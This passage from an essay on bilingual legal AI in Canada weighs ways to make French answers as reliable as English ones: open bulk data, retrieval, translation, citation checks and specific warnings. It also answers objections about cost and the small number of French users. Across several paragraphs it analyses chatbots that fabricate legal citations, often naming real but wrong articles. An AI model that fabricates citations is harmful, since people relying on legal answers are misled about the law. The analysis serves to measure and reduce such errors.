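|---|---|---|---|
| Open bulk data | Improves | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Better retrieval models | No effect | Improves | No direct effect |
| Translations and summaries | Adds text in the user's language | Improves | Can help or introduce errors |
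| Checking citations against official texts | No effect | No effect | Blocks some errors |
| Warnings about missing versions or cases | No effect | No effect | No effect, but users know what to check |

In the invented example that introduced this chain, French speakers got a sound answer half the time. Raising coverage alone to the English level would lift that to 68%, while raising retrieval alone to the English level would lift it to 57%. Even perfect retrieval and faithfulness could not lift it above 70%, because the collection would still lack the right authority for 30% of questions.

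Where coverage is the problem, open bulk data should come first. Coverage is probably the problem for Canadian court decisions, since the open A2AJ dataset has none from the provincial courts of Quebec or New Brunswick. Courts would have to address the privacy concerns CanLII has raised, perhaps by giving the data only to developers who agree to keep people's names out of search engines. However, bulk data can't supply a French version of a decision if none exists.

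Better retrieval is likely to help more with statutes in bilingual jurisdictions, because both language versions are usually available already. The Belgian results suggest that fine-tuning a small model can be enough if someone can supply questions and matching articles in the weaker language.

Translation can make a decision easier to find and read, but full translation is expensive, and errors can misstate the law. For old decisions, developers could also use existing French text. The Supreme Court's current judgments are in both languages and often discuss older cases, so a French search could find an English-only decision through the French versions of later judgments that cite it. However, a translated excerpt may not be enough to understand the old case, as the lawyer Denis Frawley points out in National Magazine.

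Checking every citation takes little effort and is useful, but Alrajeh probably overstates its effect. Alrajeh argues that looking up each cited article before display, as the benchmark's scoring program does, would turn nearly all the fabrications into warnings. But the scoring program had the correct answers, which a live tool lacks. Most of the false citations pointed to real articles, often close to the right one, so they would pass a check that the article exists. The tool would also have to compare the article's content with the question, or show the text to the user.

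The check would help the chatbot in the earlier example only modestly. If 9 of its 27 French fabrications cited authorities that do not exist, the check would turn those 9 into refusals. Fabrications would fall from 30% of citations to 22% (18 of 81), but the number of correct answers would stay at 63. If the chatbot checked case citations against a collection missing many French decisions, it could also delete correct citations.

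Warnings could stop people from relying on incomplete answers, though they don't make the answers more accurate. A useful warning for the tenant in Moncton would be that the tool searched no New Brunswick decisions, or that it used only the English version of the statute and the French version has equal force. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not help the tenant know what to look for. The software can generate the specific warnings from a list of the collection's contents, without using the model to determine whether two texts conflict.

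### Objections from cost and small numbers

The simplest objection is that equality costs too much. Meehan gives the example of *Miller v. King*, a 1904 Supreme Court decision on a worker's compensation claim that no court has cited in 120 years, and asks whether it ever needs translating. Étienne-Alexis Boucher of Droits collectifs Québec, which sued over the old decisions, replies that the Supreme Court has itself refused to accept a lack of resources as an excuse for violating fundamental rights. The 2019 government guide states that substantive equality "is not measured by cost or other practical considerations".

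Those principles apply to public bodies that have a language duty, and the Federal Court found no duty to translate the old decisions. A private company can more easily object to the cost. But a standard based on users' questions would not require anyone to translate *Miller v. King* unless people needed it. Developers could also start with cheap measures, such as loading both versions of each statute and listing the courts missing from the collection.

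Testing is affordable too. If two jurists each spent ten minutes on each of the 940 answers in the paired example, grading would take about 313 hours in total. Writing the questions would take more time, but a government could pay for one set and use it to test every company's tool. It would have to keep the questions private so that companies couldn't train their models on them.

Another objection to equal reliability is that too few people use the smaller language. Suppose a chatbot receives 900 English questions and 100 French ones, with fabrication rates of 20% and 30%. It produces 180 fabrications in English and 30 in French. Cutting the English rate by 2 points would prevent 18 fabrications, while lowering the French rate to 20% would prevent 10. A developer who wanted the fewest errors overall would work on English first.

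This is a reasonable way to allocate effort on a commercial product, but it conflicts with equal service because each French speaker faces a higher risk. Under Canadian law, the number of speakers can determine whether a federal office has to offer a bilingual service, but once it does, the quality must be equal in both languages.

Poor service can also cause low use. In the old Quebec survey, 52% of the lawyers reported that clients feared a negative effect if they proceeded in English, and court staff described English speakers who chose French even where the court could hear them in English. French speakers who get bad answers from a chatbot may likewise switch to English, and usage figures would then understate the need for French.
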